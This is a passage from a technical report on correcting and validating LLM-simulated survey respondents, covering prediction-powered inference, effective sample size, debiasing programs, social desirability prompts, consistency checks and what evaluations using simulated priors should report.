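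Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, recommend this approach for simulated respondents. They treat people's answers as the gold standard and the model's predictions as observations that may or may not be informative. *Large Language Models* (2024), a framework for using these models in economics, explains that some human answers are necessary because the simulation would otherwise have to reproduce people's behaviour without error.

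### Why identical answers add nothing

In the example, the 100 people alone would have given an estimate of 52%, so the 10,000 simulated people changed it by one point. The simulation is worth using only if it also makes the estimate more precise. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, use a version of the formula that gives the simulated answers a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

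$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda\hat y_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-\lambda\hat y_j),$$

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda)=\frac{\lambda^2\,\text{Var}(\hat y)}{N}+\frac{\text{Var}(y-\lambda\hat y)}{n}.$$

This is the original method when $\lambda=1$, and when $\lambda=0$ it is the average of the human sample, which doesn't use the simulation and has variance $\text{Var}(y)/n$.

Now suppose every simulated person gives the same answer, $c$. The first term of the variance is zero because the simulated answers don't vary. Subtracting the constant $\lambda c$ from every human answer doesn't change how much those answers vary, so

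$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda)=0+\frac{\text{Var}(y-\lambda c)}{n}=\frac{\text{Var}(y)}{n}.$$

This is the variance of the human sample alone, so even a million simulated people would add no precision. The simulated people in Lam and colleagues' study were unanimous on eight of 27 questions.

Answers that are nearly unanimous can even make the estimate worse. In the press-freedom example, three of the 100 simulated counterparts don't know the fact. If they are no more likely than the others to represent real people who don't know it, the standard error with $\lambda=1$ is 5.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this weakness by choosing $\lambda$ from the data. When $N$ is very large, the best choice reduces the variance to

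$$(1-\rho^2)\,\frac{\text{Var}(y)}{n},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between people's answers and those of their simulated counterparts. The *effective sample size*, the number of people who would give the same precision without any simulation, is then $n/(1-\rho^2)$. Even if all three uninformed counterparts represented uninformed people, the 100 people in the example would be worth only about 103.

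Under the formula, simulators that predict individuals poorly add little precision to an average. The best correlation between simulated and real first ratings in Proma and colleagues' study was 0.31, which would make an average from 100 people about as precise as one from 111. In Wang's European study, the typical correlation within countries was at most 0.03, which would add the equivalent of about a tenth of a person to those 100.

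### How many people is a simulation worth?

Krsteski and colleagues tested the correction on three survey questions, about what people had eaten the previous day, their standard of living and the Supreme Court. They simulated the answers with two prompting methods and two fine-tuning methods, and used 100 human answers for each correction. In the table, bias is the error as a percentage of the true average. The bias figures are averages over the three questions, and the last column gives the full range of results.

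| | Bias | Change in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated answers alone | 35–86% | |
| Corrected with $\lambda=1$ | 7–19% | −73% to −14% |
| Corrected with the best $\lambda$ | 3–5% | +1% to +14% |

The correction removed most of the bias, but mainly by relying on the 100 people. The average weight given to the simulated answers was 0.3 for the question about living standards, 0.15 for the one about food and 0.05 for the one about the Supreme Court, so the estimates were close to what the human samples would have given alone. The largest gain was equivalent to adding only 14 people, who would cost about $15 at the $1.10 each that Batista and Griffiths paid for a short task. The gains also shrank as the human sample grew from 50 to 200. The models were small, with GPT-4o mini probably the strongest, so better simulators might add more.

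In one study that divided 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning the simulator and correcting its results, bias was lowest when 20% went to fine-tuning and 80% to correction. An evaluator can't use the same answers for both, because the simulator would look more accurate on the people it was trained on than on other people.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, estimated how many human respondents a simulation can replace by itself. For questions with known human results, they calculated a confidence interval from the first $k$ simulated answers to each question, then found the largest $k$ at which the intervals still contained the human average for nearly all the questions. Using more simulated answers narrows the interval but doesn't move its centre towards the human average. In their illustration, where the true share is 40%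 and the simulated share is 60%, an interval based on 18 or more simulated answers excludes the true share.

After an adjustment for extra width built into the intervals, GPT-4o was worth an estimated 58 people on opinion questions, the most of the eight models tested. On school maths questions, every model was worth about 20 people or fewer. The margin of error for a yes-or-no poll of 58 people is about 13 percentage points, and for 20 people it is about 22.

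An evaluator can't add these 58 people to a human sample of 100 and claim the precision of a sample of 158. Sampling errors tend to cancel out as a poll grows, but the simulator's error on a question affects all its answers to that question. The estimate of 58 also depends on having human results for similar questions.

### From a corrected average to a corrected score

A correction for the whole population can make the estimate for one group worse. Pew's digital twins put approval of U.S. strikes against Iran at 48%, when the real figure was 36%. Subtracting 12 points from everyone would correct the total. But the estimate for Democrats was already right, at 9%, and would become −3%. The estimate for Republicans would fall from 93% to 81%, still 14 points too high. Krsteski and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their food survey. The correction reduced the error for six of seven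 groups but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. Correcting each group separately avoids the problem but requires enough people from every group.

A correct average prior can also give the wrong informativeness score if people's beliefs differ widely. Correcting the score itself is better, since the formula works for any number an evaluator can calculate for each person. The evaluator would ask the 100 people for their probabilities, calculate a score for each person and for each simulated counterpart, and use the average gap to correct the simulated score.

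To correct a score based on the gain in accuracy, the 100 people would also have to read the reply and state their posteriors. The correction would then cover errors in how simulated users change their minds as well as errors in their priors. The gain in accuracy also suits this method better than surprisal, which becomes infinite if one person gives a true claim a 0% chance. None of these studies tested the correction on informativeness scores, so using it for them extends the studies' work.

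An evaluator could compare two assistants by randomly assigning people to read a reply from one or the other. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka study how to use a model's predictions as extra measurements in such experiments instead of as substitutes for people. Their software package, *mixedsubjects* (2026), offers seven ways to estimate the difference between the groups and calculates how to divide a budget between human and simulated answers.

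These corrections improve averages but don't make each simulated person's answer more accurate. Individuals are hard to predict because even people who share many traits can answer very differently. In one example from *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, Gligorić's presentation of the work with Krsteski, women aged 66 to 70 with the same weight range, ethnicity and lack of a special diet reported eating anywhere from about 500 to 2,500 calories a day. Gligorić suggests collecting more of the human responses from people whose answers the model is least confident about.

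### Learning a correction for a fixed model

Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, leave the language models unchanged and train a separate program to turn their answers into better predictions of human answers. To predict the public's average answer, the program receives the question and GPT-4o's answers as 50 different personas. To predict one person's answer, it receives the question, the person's details and one answer from each of eight models playing that person. They train the program on 80% of the human data and test it on the rest.

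The program receives all the simulated answers because averaging them can discard useful information. Fifty answers of 3 have the same average as 25 answers of 1 and 25 of 5, but the second set may indicate a divided public. In a test on artificial data where the spread mattered, the program's squared error was 0.148 with only the average and 0.077 with every answer.

The table gives the average error, in steps on the answer scale, for two sets of survey questions. Jiang and Liu describe their errors as points on a 0-to-100 scale, but their accuracy figures imply that the errors are in hundredths of a step, so the table divides them by 100.

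| | OpinionQA, public's average | OpinionQA, one person | Twin-2K-500, public's average | Twin-2K-500, one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without correction | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Program trained without simulated answers | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Program trained with all simulated answers | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

The correction roughly halved the error for the public's average, and the simulated answers contributed much of that improvement. For individuals, however, the program achieved 86% of the improvement on OpinionQA and 76% on Twin-2K-500 without simulated answers. This is probably because the researchers randomly split the individual data by pairs of people and questions, so the program had usually seen other people's answers to the same question. Those answers don't exist for a new claim. The result for the public's average is more relevant because the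 test questions were new to the program, though they came from the same surveys as the training questions.

Jiang and Liu report their largest improvement for individuals, 71%, on school maths questions. But the program predicted the average of the option numbers (1 to 4) that similar students chose, which doesn't show whether they knew the answer. Nearly all of this improvement also came without simulated answers.

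### Reducing socially desirable answers

Simulated people may state the belief that sounds most acceptable. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tried to reduce this by changing the prompt. They followed Sun and colleagues' method, using ten questions from the American National Election Studies.

One version of the prompt used more neutral wording and asked how "this respondent" would answer, instead of addressing the model as "you". The others each reversed the question's meaning, encouraged analytical thinking, or encouraged sincerity. The researchers measured how far the model's answers were from the human ones overall and whether they leaned too far towards the desirable option. They counted a change as a reduction in bias only if both measures improved, because a prompt can bring the answers closer to people's for unrelated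 reasons.

The neutral third-person version helped two of the three models. Reversing the question had mixed results, and the other two versions had no consistent benefit. According to the researchers' analysis, most of the improvements might not extend to other questions. The third-person framing alone was the most reliable change. It improved both measures for the smaller Llama model and reduced GPT-4.1-mini's lean towards desirable answers.

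An evaluator could apply this by asking "How likely would this man think it is that the claim is true?" in the prompt about the neighbour. The change is easy to make, but only human data can show whether it helps for a given claim. The answers that the researchers classed as more socially desirable were also the more left-leaning ones, so the new wording may partly correct a political lean. Real people also give interviewers socially acceptable answers, so a simulation that matched a survey perfectly would reproduce what people say, which may differ from what they believe.

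### Checks that need little or no human data

Some errors can be detected from the simulated answers alone. If a model puts men's average rating of a claim's harmfulness at 2 out of 6 and women's at 4, an average of 5 for men and women together can't also be right. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) builds two tests on this principle. The weak test checks how often the simulated overall average lies between the averages for men and women. The strong test checks whether a single mix of men and women, such as half and half, could explain the overall averages for every claim on a topic.

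They applied both tests to 96 combinations of six models, four divisive topics and four prompts. Only 12 combinations passed the weak test when it required consistent averages for at least 80% of claims, and two passed at 90%. More combinations, 19, passed the strong test, partly because it assumes consistency until the data show otherwise. In some cases, Amazon's Titan model passed with every possible mix, from all men to all women, which suggests that the data were too noisy to rule out any mix. Noise can instead make the weak test fail, because when the simulated averages for men and women are almost the same, it can easily put the overall average outside them.

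A second check compares simulated group differences with those expected from expert judgment or a small survey. Men and women should agree on how harmful statements such as "A circle is round" are, but should differ on some claims about abortion. None of the nine models met both expectations. GPT-4 showed no gender difference on the plain facts, but almost none on abortion. One version of GPT-3.5 showed a difference of 3.4 points on abortion, but also one of 0.45 on the plain facts. Fine-tuning and examples of human answers generally improved results on this check but did not substantially improve logical consistency.

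An evaluator could check simulated priors for consistency by prompting a model for the average belief of nurses, of everyone else and of the whole population. The third average should lie between the first two. For a single persona, the probabilities of a claim and its opposite should add up to 100%. Failing either check reveals a problem, but consistent answers can still be wrong. For example, if a model estimated that 98% of men, 98% of women and 98% of adults overall know about press freedom, its estimates would be consistent but far too high.

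Using unrelated models as the simulator and the judge also requires no human data, but it can't reveal errors that the models share. Collecting people's real priors for a few claims can reveal these errors, because the evaluator can then measure the simulator's error and the judge's error separately, instead of only the difference between them.

### Where corrections fail

A simulated prior can't be corrected for a claim that no people have been asked about, and borrowing a correction from another question can make it worse. On whether the First Amendment protects influencers' opinions, 70% of Pew's twins answered correctly, compared with 65% of adults. Applying the 45-point correction from the press-freedom example would lower the estimate to 25% and increase the error from 5 points to 40. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) likewise argues that a model's success on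 some tasks is not enough evidence to expect success on related ones.

Fine-tuning on a wide range of human data may transfer better. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes a study that trained two models on about 2.9 million answers from social science experiments. Their prediction errors on new experiments were 26% and 30% lower than GPT-4o's, which is useful but leaves most of the error.

A correction also can't represent people who are missing from the human sample. In *Hybrid Panels*, Romberg, Gummer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,201 people in Germany about joining a panel that combines human and AI-generated answers. They found that 69% would be likely to join, compared with 83% for an ordinary panel. Those likely to join the combined panel had more positive attitudes towards AI. If such volunteers supplied the human data for testing AI assistants, the corrected results might not apply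 to people who distrust AI.

Some of the human answers may also come from AI. In the same survey, 6% of participants said they used AI to write responses or choose answers in their work on the recruitment platform. If 6% of the people in the press-freedom sample got the right answer from an assistant, the measured share would rise from 52% to about 55%.

### What to report about the priors

Romberg and colleagues plan to document their choice of model with a published checklist and to test it on survey data that nobody has published yet, so that the model can't have learned the results. They also plan to report which groups and questions it predicts worst. An evaluation that uses simulated priors should report:

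- which priors came from people, which from existing surveys and which from a simulation;
- the simulator's name and version, the personas, the exact question and the answer format;
- how many people supplied human data, when and how the evaluator recruited them, and which groups were missing;
- the average gap between human and simulated answers, with its margin of error, and the effective sample size after any correction;
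- how much the simulated beliefs vary compared with people's, and the groups and claims with the largest errors;
- whether the simulator could have seen the human answers in training, and whether it is related to the judge or any assistant under test;
- whether the ranking of the assistants changes when human priors replace the simulated ones.
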